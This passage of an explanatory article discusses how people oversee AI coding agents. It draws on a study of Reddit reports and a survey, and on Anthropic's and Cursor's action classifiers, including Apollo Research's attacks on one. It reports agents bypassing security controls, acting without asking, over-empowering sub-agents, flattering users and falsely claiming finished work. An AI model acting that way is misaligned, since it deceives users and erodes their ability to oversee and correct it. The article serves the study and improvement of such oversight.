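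Across all 23 categories, the Reddit ranking had almost no relation to the survey ranking. Asking people to recall failures was no more reliable. Before showing people any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a failure they had experienced, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it recognised it.

Over time, the share of Reddit reports about agents not following instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21%, while the share about agents wasting time or resources, or stopping too early, rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks with more room for waste. That is plausible, but the second share may have risen only because complaints about instructions became rarer. The figures don't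 show whether agents fail more or less often per task.

### Are the worst failures the hardest to notice?

The survey participants also rated how serious each category of failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the more serious failures would be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated bypassing a security control, acting without asking, and giving sub-agents too much power as both serious and hard to notice. They rated asking too often among the least serious.

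This is worrying for anyone who relies on a person to catch mistakes, but the ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured which failures people missed. Differences in the raters' experience may also explain part of the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, so a failure that few raters have met will tend to seem both more serious and harder to notice. The researchers allowed for experience in some analyses, but the correlation across categories doesn't separate its effect from a real link between how serious a failure is and how hard it is to notice.

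The survey can't count failures that users didn't notice either. If an agent disabled a security check and its user never found out, she would truthfully say that it hadn't happened to her. The low figure for bypassed controls could mean that agents rarely bypass them, that users rarely notice, or some of both.

### Which remedies help?

A better display can make a system more transparent, but the National Academies report cautions that this helps only once a person is looking at the system. A person with other work to do usually isn't, so the display also needs to draw her attention to unusual events. Warning her about every event would bring back the approval fatigue. Mittal and colleagues note that a raw log of an agent's actions is tedious to read because it lists the steps in order without relating them to what the user asked for. They suggest grouping the steps by goal, but haven't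 tested this.

A summary is quicker to read than a log, but the agent usually writes it. About a tenth of the Reddit instances involved an agent falsely reporting what it had done. In one, an agent said it had finished its changes, but the user later found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged. One survey participant routinely read the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues propose that the surrounding software provide evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay. This should be harder for the agent to get wrong, though it still takes time to review.

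Users most often respond to a failure by changing their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term measures in the survey. People who had experienced a failure favoured changing instructions or checking by hand, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest limiting the agent's permissions. New instructions are quick to write, but an agent that ignored earlier ones may ignore these too. Restricting its permissions takes more work but should be more reliable.

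Giving people regular turns at the task has better experimental support. The National Academies cite studies in which switching between manual and automatic control reduced workload, kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. They also cite a review by Calhoun (2021), which found that performance and workload were generally better when the person, rather than the system, decided when to switch. People also preferred this, but few studies have compared the two. It is less clear how taking turns would work with an AI agent. A programmer could write some of the code herself each week, though she would lose some of the benefit of delegating.

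Selective review reduces the number of decisions people have to make. In auto mode, the classifier lets most actions through, and when it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, has a similar classifier. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Someone who sees one request a day may well read it, but neither Anthropic nor Cursor has published a test of whether people judge these rarer requests more carefully.

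The classifier makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Its miss rate on those attacks and on a set that Anthropic hadn't seen fell from 12% to 7%. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. But a user who knows that a classifier is checking everything has less reason to look for herself, and she won't see the commands it wrongly allows.

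If the classifier blocks Claude three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. After a long period with nothing to approve, she then has to judge a run of actions in a session that the classifier flagged as unusually risky. Anthropic could make this easier by showing her what the classifier blocked and why before asking her to decide. The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.
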